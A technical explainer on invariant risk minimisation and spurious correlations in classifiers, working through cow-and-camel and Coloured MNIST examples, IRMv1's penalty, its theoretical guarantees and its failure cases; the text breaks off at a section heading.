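# Invariant risk minimisation and the decorrelation of representations from spurious features: theory and limits

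## Spurious features, environments and three meanings of invariance

A feature of a classifier's input is *spurious* if its relation to the label changes with the source of the data. Such a feature may predict the label in the training examples but not elsewhere. An *invariant* feature has the same relation to the label in every source. Invariant risk minimisation, a training method from 2019, and several related methods are designed to make a model predict from invariant features alone. They differ in what must stay constant across sources.

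The standard example is a classifier that has to tell cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show grass and most photographs of camels show sand, so a model can do well by sorting green pictures from beige ones. It then fails on a cow on a beach. The example goes back to *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, in which Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) tested a commercial image tagger on photographs of cows. The tagger recognised a cow in an alpine pasture with confidence 0.99. For one picture of cows by the sea, its top five labels mentioned water and shore but no animal, and for another, the most specific animal label was "mammal".

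Three photographs are weak evidence, but Beery and colleagues also measured the effect with camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by passing animals. Their classifier misclassified 19% of new pictures from the locations it had trained on and 41% of pictures from locations it had never seen. Cropping each picture to the animal reduced these error rates to 8% and 20%, but the ratio between them grew. The background is therefore only part of the problem, since a new location also changes the lighting and viewing angle.

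Larger models still rely on spurious features. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 vision-language models on 124 kinds of spurious correlation, and the best scored 37.1%. Some of that low score comes from selection, because the benchmark started from questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o had got wrong. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) also treats reliance on backgrounds as an unsolved problem in such models.

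### Why ordinary training uses the background

Take 1,000 training photographs, divided as follows.

| | Grass | Sand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Camel | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The label Y is the animal, the spurious feature S is the background, and the invariant feature C is the animal's shape, which fully determines the label in this table. A rule based on the background gets 900 of the 1,000 pictures right, while one based on shape gets them all right. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over the pooled training data, so on these numbers it should learn the rule based on shape.

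ERM's failure is usually, and often correctly, explained by shape being a noisy guide in practice, so that the background adds information. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) showed that ERM can also fail without any such noise. It reduced the cow and camel data to four points. Shape is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and the background, also coded ±1, agrees with the label with probability p, which is 0.9 in the table. Gradient descent trains the model by making many small changes to its weights. At the start every example has about the same loss, so the first change to each weight is proportional to the average of feature times label. That average is 1 for shape and p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, here 0.8, for the background.

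So the model gives the background some weight at the first step. Later steps reduce the background's influence relative to shape, because the straight line that separates the four points with the widest margin gives the background no weight. But the steps shrink as the loss falls, so this relative influence decays only about as fast as 1/ln t, where t is training time. With p = 0.5, the first step gives the background no weight, and neither do later steps.

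The push also depends on how prominent each feature is. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) scales shape by a strength β_c and background by a strength β_s, and uses the condition β_s(2α − 1) > β_c, where α corresponds to p. The first step moves the background's weight further than shape's weight exactly when this condition holds. At 90% agreement, it holds if the background is more than 1.25 times as strong as shape.

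Nagarajan and colleagues found a second mechanism in the geometry of real images. A linear classifier needs larger weights to separate many images by shape than to separate a few. Training tends towards solutions with small weights, and the weights can stay smaller if the classifier uses the background for the 900 typical pictures and shape only for the 100 exceptions. They observed the growth in weights on two standard image collections and took it as given, but could only guess why it happens. To separate the two mechanisms, they started from a dataset in which every image appeared once with a spurious feature that agreed with its label and once with one that disagreed. They then duplicated the agreeing copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplication doesn't change the geometry, yet networks trained on the unbalanced set relied more on the spurious feature.

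Memorisation makes the problem worse, and it means that perfect training accuracy is no evidence that a model has learned what a cow looks like. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) simulated cows and camels with the table's 90% agreement and a background that was easier to learn than shape. When the inputs held only shape and background, the model first learned the background, then moved to shape, because only the minority pictures still produced errors. When each input also carried its own random detail, the model used that detail to memorise the minority. Its training loss fell to zero, so no error remained to push it towards shape, and it predicted from the background on new pictures. Bayat and colleagues proved that a linear model fails in this way with probability approaching one if there is enough random detail and the background is learned fast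 enough.

### Environments and risk

The pooled table leaves out useful information about where each picture came from. An *environment* is a source or condition of data collection with its own joint distribution of inputs and labels. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives a version of the example in which 80% of the cows in one environment stand on green pasture and 90% in another, perhaps because the pictures come from a different country. The change from 80% to 90% indicates that the background is unreliable, and shuffling the two sources together removes that information.

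A little notation covers the rest. A *representation* φ turns the input X into features φ(X), and a classifier w turns those features into a prediction, so the whole predictor is f(X) = w(φ(X)). Its *risk* in environment e is its average loss there:

R^e(f) = E[ℓ(f(X^e), Y^e)],

where ℓ is the loss on a single example. The *out-of-distribution risk* is the worst risk over all environments, including those that supplied no training data:

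R^OOD(f) = max over e of R^e(f).

If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, the background rule has risk 0.1 on the data in the table. Its risk is 0.5 where each animal appears equally often on both backgrounds, and 1 where every cow stands on sand and every camel on grass. The shape rule has risk 0 in all three cases.

"All environments" needs a limit, though. If some environment could exchange the words "cow" and "camel", no predictor would have a low worst-case risk. The limit that most of this literature uses comes from causal inference. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, began with the fact that a target's direct causes, taken together, predict it in the same way whatever an experimenter does to the other variables. In the linear case they assume

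Y^e = μ + γ·X^e + ε^e,

where the coefficients γ are non-zero only for a certain set of variables, and the noise ε^e is independent of those variables and has the same distribution in every environment. They proved that the direct causes of Y form such a set, provided that the environments arise from interventions on variables other than Y itself.

Their method, invariant causal prediction, reverses this reasoning. It tests every subset of variables for a stable relation to the target and keeps only the variables common to all subsets that pass. In data from gene-knockout experiments, for instance, the activity of one gene varied more with interventions than without them, but the difference was no longer significant after conditioning on the activity of a second gene. The second gene is therefore a candidate cause. The method is designed to be cautious, and if the environments are all alike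 and the variables are jointly Gaussian, every subset passes, including the empty one, so it identifies no causes.

Searching over subsets of variables is poorly suited to photographs, because a single pixel is not a plausible cause of the label and the number of subsets doubles with each added variable. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced the search with a learned representation, on which the same classifier must be optimal in every training environment.

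### Three requirements

Researchers use "invariance" for at least three different conditions. E denotes the environment an example comes from, and A ⊥ B | D means that A is independent of B once D is known.

1. **The label is independent of the environment given the representation:** Y ⊥ E | φ(X). Pictures with the same features have the same chance of showing a cow in every environment.
2. **Full independence:** φ(X) ⊥ S. The representation has the same distribution on grass as on sand.
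3. **Independence within each label:** φ(X) ⊥ S | Y. Cows on grass and cows on sand have the same distribution of features, and so do camels.

The first meaning continues the idea of invariant causal prediction. Invariant risk minimisation aims for this kind of invariance, and Lopez-Paz (2026) points out in *Against All Likelihood* that the method's criterion coincides with it for the cross-entropy loss when the choice of classifier is unrestricted. With squared error, the method requires only that the average label for each value of the features be the same across environments, so the noise around that average may differ.

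The other two conditions need a record of the background, which makes S a *nuisance* in the technical sense, but they don't need environments. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) derives both from a stronger requirement, that changing only the nuisance in an input should not change the prediction. Which condition follows depends on the causal structure. If the label causes the input, as a reviewer's opinion of a film causes the text of the review, the requirement implies independence within each label. If the input causes the label, as the text of a product review causes readers to vote it helpful, and a hidden common cause links nuisance and label, the requirement implies full independence. Fairness researchers call independence within each label equalised odds and full independence demographic parity.

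For photographs, the causal direction is debatable. The animal causes the pixels, but a person then looks at the pixels and writes the label. Arjovsky and colleagues discuss both readings. The choice matters because enforcing the wrong invariance condition can make a model depend more on the spurious factors, as Wang and Veitch (2022) warn in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*. They state all three conditions with E in place of S.

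Neither independence condition guarantees that a representation stays the same when only the background changes. Suppose a random half of the pictures carry a watermark, unrelated to animal or background, and a representation records only whether a picture has both the watermark and grass, or neither. This feature is equally likely to take either value on grass and on sand, for both cows and camels, so it satisfies both conditions. Yet changing the background of any single picture flips it. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes, 2023) proves more generally that the independence conditions put no bound on how much predictions can change in response to the nuisance.

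### The table under each requirement

Suppose the representation is a perfect classifier, so that φ(X) equals Y. We can check the first requirement by splitting the table into two environments of 500 pictures, one with cells 210, 40, 40, 210 and the other with 240, 10, 10, 240. In both, φ(X) determines the label, so the environment adds no information about it and the requirement holds. A representation that kept only the background would fail, because cows make up 84% of the pictures with grass in the first environment and 96% in the second.

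The third requirement holds as well. Every cow gets the value "cow" on either background, and every camel the value "camel".

Full independence fails here because the classifier outputs "cow" for 450 of the 500 pictures on grass (90%) and 50 of the 500 on sand (10%). It makes no mistakes and never uses the background, but its output is correlated with the background because the type of animal is. Any classifier that satisfied full independence on this table would have to mislabel some of the animals.

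A short calculation shows where the conflict comes from. For any representation that satisfies the third requirement, and any value v it can take,

P(v | grass) − P(v | sand) = [P(v | cow) − P(v | camel)] × [P(cow | grass) − P(cow | sand)].

Full independence requires the left side to be zero for every v. This happens only if the first bracket is zero for every v, so the representation does not distinguish cows from camels, or if the second bracket is zero, so both backgrounds have the same share of cows. In the table, the second bracket is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which is the same 2p − 1 that pushed ordinary training towards the background.

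### What "balanced" means

Label and background are not independent in the table, although by some standards it is already balanced. It has as many cows as camels. If each background, grass or sand, counts as a *bin*, a group of examples with similar values of the spurious feature, the two bins are equal in size and their shares of cows, 90% and 10%, are equally far from one half. Label and background would be independent if each of the four cells held 250 pictures. They would also be independent if there were 400 cows and 400 camels on grass and 100 of each on sand, although the bins would then have very different sizes. In either case the perfect classifier would satisfy all three requirements.

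The third requirement does not need that kind of balance, but it does need *overlap*, meaning that every combination of label and background occurs. If the two 50s were zeros, all cows would stand on grass. There would be no cows on another background to compare them with, and a representation that records only the background would satisfy the requirement.

The first requirement is sensitive to the label proportions in each environment, although this doesn't show when the classifier is perfect. Suppose the representation identifies the animal's shape correctly 90% of the time, for cows and camels alike. If half the animals in an environment are cows, 90% of those identified as cows are cows. If only a fifth are cows, that figure falls to 69%, so the requirement fails even though the representation doesn't use the background. The next nine cases, which range from a two-variable regression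 to graph classifiers and reward models, test how much each requirement depends on some form of balance.

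## A two-variable regression and coloured digits: how invariant risk minimisation works

Arjovsky and colleagues introduced invariant risk minimisation (IRM) with a regression small enough to solve by hand. It has two inputs. X₁ causes the target Y, and X₂ is an effect of Y:

X₁ ~ Gaussian(0, e²)

Y = X₁ + Gaussian(0, e²)

X₂ = Y + Gaussian(0, 1)

The number e labels the environment and sets its noise scale. Raising e increases both the spread of X₁ and the noise added to X₁ to produce Y, but X₂ is always Y plus unit-variance noise. In the cow and camel example, X₁ corresponds to the animal's shape and X₂ to the background.

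### Three regressions

A least-squares fit depends only on variances and covariances. Here Var(X₁) = e², Var(X₂) = 2e² + 1 and Cov(X₁, X₂) = e². The covariances with the target are Cov(X₁, Y) = e² and Cov(X₂, Y) = 2e².

With a single input, the best coefficient is its covariance with Y divided by its variance. For X₁ this is e²/e² = 1, and for X₂ it is 2e²/(2e² + 1). With both inputs, the coefficients α₁ and α₂ solve

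e²α₁ + e²α₂ = e²

e²α₁ + (2e² + 1)α₂ = 2e².

From the upper equation, α₁ = 1 − α₂. Substituting this into the lower one gives α₂ = e²/(e² + 1) and α₁ = 1/(e² + 1). Arjovsky and colleagues took e² = 10 and e² = 20 as the training environments, which gives these values:

| Inputs used | Coefficients at e² = 10 | Coefficients at e² = 20 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 10 and 20 |
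| X₂ | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.95 and 0.98 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 | 0.91 and 0.95 |

Only the regression on X₁ alone has the same coefficient in both environments. It also has by far the largest error, so ordinary training, which minimises error, favours the other regressions. Pooling equal amounts of data from the two environments gives the same covariances as a single environment with e² = 15, so ERM learns the rule 0.0625·X₁ + 0.9375·X₂.

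This rule predicts well until something interferes with X₂. If X₂ is fixed at zero in an environment with e² = 10, the rule's squared error rises from 0.92 to 18.8, compared with 10 for the rule Ŷ = X₁. If X₂ is fixed at one million, the error is close to 10¹². Any nonzero weight on X₂ makes the worst-case risk infinite, because X₂ can take any value in a new environment. The squared error of Ŷ = X₁ never exceeds the variance of the noise in Y, which Arjovsky and colleagues assume to be bounded.

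Several older methods also fail to find this rule. One is robust optimisation, which minimises the largest training risk, after subtracting a baseline for each environment if desired. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that its solution also minimises some weighted average of the training risks. In this example, any such average is equivalent to the risk in a single environment with e² between 10 and 20, so the weight on X₂ stays between 0.909 and 0.952 whatever the baselines.

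Matching the distribution of the representation across environments does worse still. This is the full independence requirement, with the environment in place of the nuisance. The variance of aX₁ + bX₂ is e²[(a + b)² + b²] + b², which is the same in both environments only if a and b are both zero. Invariant causal prediction requires the noise around the regression to have the same distribution in every environment. It rejects even X₁, because the noise around the regression on X₁ has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other.

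### The two-level problem

IRM looks for a representation φ and a classifier w that solve

minimise over φ and w: Σₑ R^e(w∘φ)

subject to: w minimises R^e(w̄∘φ) over all classifiers w̄, for every training environment e.

Here w∘φ means applying φ and then w. The function w is usually called the classifier, even in a regression. The problem has two levels because each constraint is itself a minimisation. The outer level minimises total error, and the inner level requires that no other classifier using the same features has lower error in any environment.

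For squared error, the constraint has a simple statistical meaning. Fix one value h of the features and suppose that the classifier outputs c there. Its expected error in environment e is

E^e[(c − Y)² | φ(X) = h] = Var^e(Y | h) + (c − E^e[Y | h])².

The variance does not depend on c, so the best output is the average label at h. An unrestricted classifier's output can be set separately for each h, so one classifier can be optimal in two environments exactly when the average label is the same in both at every h they share. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, wrote out the proof and extended it to cross-entropy for a binary label. For cross-entropy, the best output is the log-odds log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of one of the labels at h. The log-odds and the average label determine each other, so the same condition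 holds.

In the regression, the average of Y when X₁ = 3 is 3 in both environments. When X₂ = 3, the average is 2.86 in one environment and 2.93 in the other, so X₂ does not meet the invariance condition.

The condition applies only at values of h that occur in both environments. If the two environments never produce the same value, it holds trivially and excludes nothing.

### From the constraint to a penalty

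Solving an inner minimisation for every candidate representation is impractical for a neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the problem with a single loss, IRMv1, in four steps.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* first turns the constraint into a penalty and minimises Σₑ [R^e(w∘φ) + λ·D(w, φ, e)], where D measures how far w is from optimal in environment e and λ is the penalty strength.

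The penalty D should not be the squared distance between w and the environment's own least-squares classifier, although that is an obvious choice, because gradient descent can then move away from the right answer. Take the representation φ(X) = (X₁, cX₂), where c scales X₂, and the classifier w = (1, 0), which ignores X₂. For any non-zero c, the environment's own classifier is (1/(e² + 1), e²/((e² + 1)c)). Its second entry grows without limit as c shrinks, because a smaller c needs a larger weight to offset it. At e² = 10, the squared distance is 0.83 for c = 10, 1.65 for c = 1 and 83.5 for c = 0.1, but zero at c = 0, so gradient descent from a non-zero c would move c away from the right value, zero.

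The trouble comes from a matrix inverse in the least-squares formula. Multiplying through by the matrix removes it and leaves

D_lin(w, φ, e) = ‖E^e[φ(X)φ(X)ᵀ]w − E^e[φ(X)Y]‖²,

which is zero exactly when w is a least-squares optimum. In the example it equals c²e⁴, a smooth bowl with its minimum at c = 0.

The third step prevents D_lin from being reduced by rescaling that leaves every prediction unchanged. For example, dividing φ by 1,000 and multiplying w by 1,000 makes D_lin a million times smaller. Since w can offset any invertible change to φ, Arjovsky and colleagues fixed w in advance and trained only φ.

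It turns out that w can simply be the number 1.0. For linear predictors and convex, differentiable risks, they proved that a coefficient vector v is an optimal classifier on some shared representation, in every environment at once, if and only if

v·∇R^e(v) = 0 for every e.

The left side is the rate at which the risk changes when all predictions grow by a common factor. So it is enough to check that no environment would gain from scaling the predictions up or down. This gives the practical objective:

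minimise over φ: Σₑ [R^e(φ) + λ·(∂R^e(w·φ)/∂w at w = 1.0)²].

The representation φ now outputs the prediction, and w is a dummy variable used only to differentiate the risk. A zero derivative guarantees an optimum only if the risk is convex in w. Squared error and cross-entropy are convex in w when w is linear, but the risk is generally not convex for nonlinear classifiers. Arjovsky's doctoral thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021), calls designing a suitable penalty for nonlinear classifiers a completely open problem.

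Squaring a noisy gradient estimated from samples overestimates the penalty on average, so the implementation multiplies the gradients of two separate batches from the same environment, which gives an unbiased estimate.

IRMv1 is weaker than the two-level problem. Every predictor that satisfies the original constraint has zero penalty, but Kamath and colleagues showed with a counterexample that some predictors with zero penalty violate the constraint.

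### The penalty in numbers

For squared error, the derivative at w = 1 is 2(E^e[φ²] − E^e[φY]). The invariant predictor φ = X₁ has E^e[φ²] = E^e[φY] = e², so its derivative and its penalty are zero in every environment.

For the pooled rule 0.0625·X₁ + 0.9375·X₂, the derivative is +0.586 at e² = 10 and −0.586 at e² = 20. Shrinking the predictions slightly would therefore reduce the error in the first environment, and stretching them slightly would reduce it in the second. The two derivatives cancel exactly in the pooled data, so ERM leaves the rule unchanged. Squaring them before adding prevents the cancellation and gives a penalty of 0.343 in each environment.

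| Predictor | Total risk | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 30 | 0 |
| Pooled rule | 1.875 | 0.687 |

The invariant predictor therefore has the lower total loss once λ exceeds about 41.

To see which other predictors escape the penalty, take any linear rule aX₁ + bX₂. Its derivative vanishes when

e²(a² + 2ab + 2b² − a − 2b) + b² = 0.

If this holds for two different values of e², the bracket and b² must both be zero, so b = 0 and a is 0 or 1. Two environments are therefore enough to exclude every predictor except X₁ and the rule that always predicts zero. The zero rule is then rejected because its total risk, 60, is higher than that of X₁.

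With a finite penalty, the best rule does not quite reach this solution. Each environment's zero-penalty rules form an ellipse in the plane of a and b, and the two ellipses touch without crossing at the rule that uses X₁ alone. Near that point, a small weight b on X₂ adds a penalty proportional to only b⁴, but reduces prediction error in proportion to b. At λ = 1,000 the best rule still gives X₂ a weight of about 0.24, and at λ = 100,000 about 0.055. For large λ, reducing the weight tenfold takes a thousandfold increase in λ. The sample code for IRM, which trains on a version of this regression, uses λ = 100,000.

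With finite data, λ cannot be made arbitrarily large either. Sampling noise makes every correlation vary slightly between environments, and Kamath and colleagues found that the solution abruptly becomes the zero predictor once the penalty is strong enough.

### How many environments the linear guarantee needs

The argument so far covers only the training environments, and the risk in other environments depends on whether the invariance carries over to them. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* bounds the risk when it does. Suppose the loss on one example never exceeds C, the label probabilities given the features differ by at most δ between any two environments, and the expected training loss is at most ε at every feature value. Then the risk in any environment is at most ε + Cδ. For example, with a loss between 0 and 1, a training loss of at most 0.25 at every feature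 value, and probabilities that shift by up to 0.05, the risk cannot exceed 0.30.

The hard part is getting from invariance across the training environments to invariance across all environments. Arjovsky and colleagues proved a result for linear models that covers more than the two-variable example. The target is Y = γ·Z₁ + ε, where Z₁ is a vector of hidden causes and ε is noise with mean zero, independent of Z₁. A second hidden vector, Z₂, may be correlated with both Z₁ and ε. The model's only input is X, a d-dimensional linear mixture of Z₁ and Z₂ from which some linear map can recover Z₁. The data need not be Gaussian.

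The guarantee concerns a linear representation of rank r, which keeps r independent directions of the d-dimensional input and discards the other d − r. If the representation supports an invariant predictor in more than d − r + d/r training environments, and those environments are in *linear general position*, then the predictor is invariant in all environments.

Linear general position requires the environments to differ enough that, at any wrong predictor, the gradients of their risks span more than d − r dimensions. A classifier on top of φ is optimal in an environment only if that environment's gradient lies within the directions that φ discards, since otherwise changing the classifier would lower the risk. Those directions span only d − r dimensions, so they cannot contain the gradients of all the environments if the predictor is wrong. A predictor whose classifier is optimal in every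 environment must therefore be correct.

For 100 input variables, the theorem requires 200 environments if the representation has rank 1, 101 for rank 10 and 53 for rank 50. A representation that keeps more of the input needs fewer environments, but for a fixed rank the number grows linearly with the number of input variables.

Arjovsky and colleagues also proved that, given enough environments, the sets of covariance matrices that violate general position have measure zero, so matrices drawn at random from a continuous distribution would satisfy it with probability one. Real environments are not drawn this way, so the result does not guarantee general position in practice. Two random halves of one dataset have the same distribution and so add no diversity, while splitting the data by an arbitrary variable can destroy the invariance that the method is meant to find.

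Even the two-variable regression violates general position, however many values of e we add. The combination 2X₁ − X₂ has zero covariance with Y in every environment, so the best classifier on it always predicts zero, which is invariant but not the right predictor. IRM still finds X₁ because the outer level of the problem minimises error, and X₁ gives a lower error than predicting zero. The theorem gives a sufficient condition, which requires four environments for two inputs and rank 1, while the example needs only two.

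The original simulations also used fewer environments than the theorem requires. Arjovsky and colleagues used ten-dimensional X₁ and X₂ and trained on three environments with 1,000 samples each. The theorem requires 13 environments for a rank-10 representation of those 20 inputs. The team tested eight variants, some with a hidden common cause and some with the inputs scrambled by a rotation. IRM estimated the coefficients more accurately than ERM and invariant causal prediction in all eight, and its errors were usually orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's.

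Later theory suggests that such results depend on the structure of the problem. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) studied a classification model with Gaussian features, some of which have a fixed relation to the label, while the relation of d_e others changes between environments. With unlimited data and a linear representation, IRM recovers the best invariant predictor if the number of environments exceeds d_e, and otherwise relies on the changing features. This condition is demanding for images, where d_e is presumably large. *Iterative Feature Matching* (2021) describes a different algorithm that, under additional assumptions, needs a number of environments that grows only logarithmically with d_e, and proves that IRM can still need linearly many under the same assumptions.

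For nonlinear representations, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* counts degrees of freedom in the same way. A model with q parameters and p-dimensional features would need about q/p environments. But the thesis has to assume a nonlinear form of general position without proving that it usually holds, and q is very large for a neural network.

### When the two-level problem gives the lowest worst-case risk

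Toyota and Fukumizu (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, dropped the linear model and allowed any continuous representation and classifier. They split the input into X₁ and X₂ and let the environments include every distribution in which the label has the same conditional distribution given X₁. Their version of IRM requires the whole distribution of the label given the features, not just its mean, to match across environments.

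In this setting, the best prediction from X₁ alone has the lowest possible worst-case risk. For any rival that also uses X₂, there is an environment in which X₂ is pure noise, and there the rival can do no better. Toyota and Fukumizu proved that the two-level problem finds such an optimal predictor under these conditions:

- Every representation that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all environments.
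- The training environments together cover all possible values of X₁.
- The representation has at least as many dimensions as X₁.
- For squared error, the conditional density of the label given X₁ is continuous. For cross-entropy, at least two labels are possible at every value of X₁.

The number of dimensions is a design choice, and continuity is a mild assumption. Coverage is a stronger assumption, since it rules out poses or kinds of animal that appear only after training.

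The cow and camel table shows why two possible labels are needed. In the table, shape determines the label, so shape and background together also determine it in every environment, and a representation that keeps both is perfectly invariant. When the labels have no noise, invariance alone therefore gives no reason to discard the background.

The main difficulty is the condition on invariant representations, which in effect requires that no representation using X₂ at all be invariant across the training environments. Toyota and Fukumizu note that this does not hold in general, and they knew of no sufficient condition for it in their setting. Kamath and colleagues had proved something similar for narrower families. If the inputs and labels take finitely many values and the distribution depends analytically (roughly, very smoothly) on some parameters, then almost any two environments have the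 same invariant predictors as the whole family. Their proof covers unrestricted classifiers, but for the scalar classifier behind IRMv1 it needs a continuum of training environments.

Toyota and Fukumizu's theorem does not cover IRMv1 either, because it assumes an exact solution of the two-level problem. It also does not apply to the two-variable regression, where the spread of Y around X₁ changes with e and only the average stays fixed.

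### Coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on images with Coloured MNIST, a modified version of MNIST, the standard collection of greyscale handwritten digits. They made each image in three steps:

1. Give the image a preliminary label of 0 if the digit is between 0 and 4, and 1 if it is between 5 and 9.
2. Flip this label with probability 0.25 to obtain the final label.
3. Copy the final label, flip the copy with a probability that depends on the environment, and colour the digit red if the result is 1 and green if it is 0.

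The colour-flip probability was 0.2 in one training environment, 0.1 in the other and 0.9 in the test environment, so colour alone predicts the label with 80% and 90% accuracy in training but 10% in the test. The digit's shape predicts the label with 75% accuracy in all three environments, and no invariant predictor can do better because of the label noise.

Because of the label noise, colour predicts the label better than shape does in both training environments, so a model that minimises training error should follow colour whenever the two disagree.

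Arjovsky and colleagues trained small neural networks ten times with each method. The table shows average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across runs.

| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
| IRM | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 ± 0.2 | 73.0 ± 0.4 |
| Best possible invariant predictor | 75 | 75 |
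| Random guessing | 50 | 50 |

The colour rule averages 85% accuracy over the two environments, and ERM's training accuracy is higher. No rule based on shape and colour can beat 85% on new data from the same mixture, so the network must also have memorised some of the noise.

IRM scored almost 50 points higher than ERM in the test environment, without using any images from that environment or any information that colour was the problem. It scored 6 points below the greyscale model, whose designers used that knowledge. IRM also lost about 4 points between training and test, compared with half a point for the greyscale model, which suggests that it still used colour a little. A plot of label frequency against the network's output is further evidence of this. The curves for the different environments were closer together for IRM than for ERM, but they separated at extreme outputs, where Arjovsky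 and colleagues suspected there were too few examples to estimate the penalty well.

Kamath and colleagues reduced the task to two bits, which makes the optimal predictors easy to calculate. The label is ±1, one bit stands for the digit's shape and the other for its colour. With squared error, ERM outputs 0.89 when both bits are +1 and −0.31 when shape is +1 and colour is −1, so the sign of its output matches the colour bit. The two-level IRM problem gives ±0.5 according to shape alone, which is the average label given shape (0.75 − 0.25 when shape is +1). When the colours reverse, as in the test environment, ERM gets the sign wrong 90% of the time and its loss (half the squared error) is 0.985, compared with 0.5 for always predicting zero. IRM's loss is 0.375, the same as in training.

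Two environments are enough here, for much the same reason as in the regression. Kamath and colleagues checked every way of grouping the four combinations of bits and found that any two different colour-flip rates leave only two invariant predictors, the shape rule and the zero rule. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* extends this result to a hidden cause with any finite number of values. For almost every pair of flip rates, the invariant representation with the lowest training error recovers the cause exactly.

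The Coloured MNIST experiment gave an encouraging first result, but the task was designed to suit the method. Later benchmarks were less favourable, and Lopez-Paz, one of IRM's inventors, wrote in 2026 that the evidence for its superiority over ERM "was limited".

The task also has the same mix of digits and the same proportions of the two labels in all three environments. Arjovsky and colleagues pointed out that a method that matches the distribution of features within each label across environments could therefore do as well as IRM. If one environment had more sevens and fewer nines, shape would still predict the label with 75% accuracy, and IRM could still use it. But the distribution of shapes among images labelled 1 would differ between environments, so the matching method would have to discard some of the information that identifies the digit.

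## Three small models in which invariant risk minimisation fails

IRMv1 did well on coloured digits whose labels were wrong 25% of the time. Kamath and colleagues showed that with 10% label noise, its ideal solution depends on colour more than the solution of ordinary training does. They used a two-bit version of the task, where every quantity has a formula. Invariant risk minimisation fails for different reasons in two other models that are also simple enough to analyse. One has Gaussian features and too few environments. In the other, an animal's shape determines its label, so a representation can keep the background and still count as invariant.

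### Two bits

The label and both inputs take the values +1 and −1:

Y = +1 or −1 with equal probability

X₁ = Y with probability 1 − α, and −Y otherwise

X₂ = Y with probability 1 − βₑ, and −Y otherwise

X₁ stands for the digit's shape and X₂ for its colour. The flip rate α is the same in every environment, while βₑ varies. Kamath and colleagues set α to 0.1 and used two training environments, with βₑ = 0.2 and βₑ = 0.25, so shape predicts the label better than colour in both. In the test environment βₑ is 0.9, which reverses the correlation between colour and label. The loss is half the squared error, and the data are unlimited.

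| Predictor | Output when both bits are +1 | Output when shape is +1 and colour −1 | Loss at βₑ = 0.2 | Loss at βₑ = 0.25 | Loss at βₑ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.938 | 0.446 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Two-level IRM | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Scalar IRM | 0.956 | 0.294 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Scalar IRM is the problem that IRMv1 approaches as its penalty grows. It requires only that multiplying all predictions by the same factor would not lower the loss in any environment. In the test environment, its loss is about a third higher than ERM's and twice that of two-level IRM. This higher loss comes from the confidence of its predictions. The outputs of ERM and both versions of IRM still have the sign of the shape bit, so all three would classify 90% of examples correctly in any of these environments.

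Léon Bottou, one of IRM's inventors, supplied a short derivation of the bad solution. Write a = 1 − 2α and bₑ = 1 − 2βₑ for the correlations of shape and colour with the label. For a rule w₁X₁ + w₂X₂, the derivative in the penalty is zero when

w₁² + w₂² + 2abₑw₁w₂ = aw₁ + bₑw₂.

Subtracting this equation for one environment from the same equation for another leaves 2aw₁w₂ = w₂. One possibility is w₂ = 0, which gives the zero rule and the shape rule aX₁. The other is

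w₁ = 1/(2a) and w₂ = ±√(1/2 − 1/(4a²)).

At α = 0.1 these weights are 0.625 and ±0.331, and the positive sign gives the scalar IRM row of the table. Since bₑ does not appear in the formula, the rule has zero penalty at every colour-flip rate, so adding environments cannot exclude it. The square root is real only if a² exceeds 1/2, so α must be below about 0.146 or above about 0.854. The original digits have α = 0.25, which is outside both ranges.

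The extra rule has zero penalty because two errors cancel. At βₑ = 0.2, when both bits are +1, the average label is 0.946 and the rule's output of 0.956 is slightly too high. When shape is +1 and colour is −1, the average label is 0.385 and the rule's output of 0.294 is too low. Shrinking all the outputs would improve the first prediction and worsen the second, and the two effects balance exactly. Two-level IRM excludes the rule because an unrestricted classifier could correct each output separately.

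Scalar IRM then picks the zero-penalty rule with the lowest training loss. When the average βₑ in training is below about 0.29, that rule uses colour. Raising the penalty strength makes matters worse here by increasing the weight on colour from 0.25 under ERM to 0.33. The same kind of failure occurs with cross-entropy loss when α is below 0.077.

Neural networks trained on coloured digits only partly matched the theory. Kamath and colleagues trained 100 networks per method with random hyperparameters and squared error. IRMv1 had a much lower test loss than ERM at 25% label noise. The two losses were about the same at 10%, although the theory predicts a higher loss for IRMv1. IRMv1's disadvantage was more visible in a network that processed digit and colour in separate branches.

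The same experiments weaken the original evidence for IRMv1. Arjovsky and colleagues had chosen IRM's hyperparameters by accuracy in the test environment. When Kamath and colleagues chose them by the training objective instead, the selected IRMv1 model did worse on the original task than always predicting zero.

### When the exact principle chooses badly

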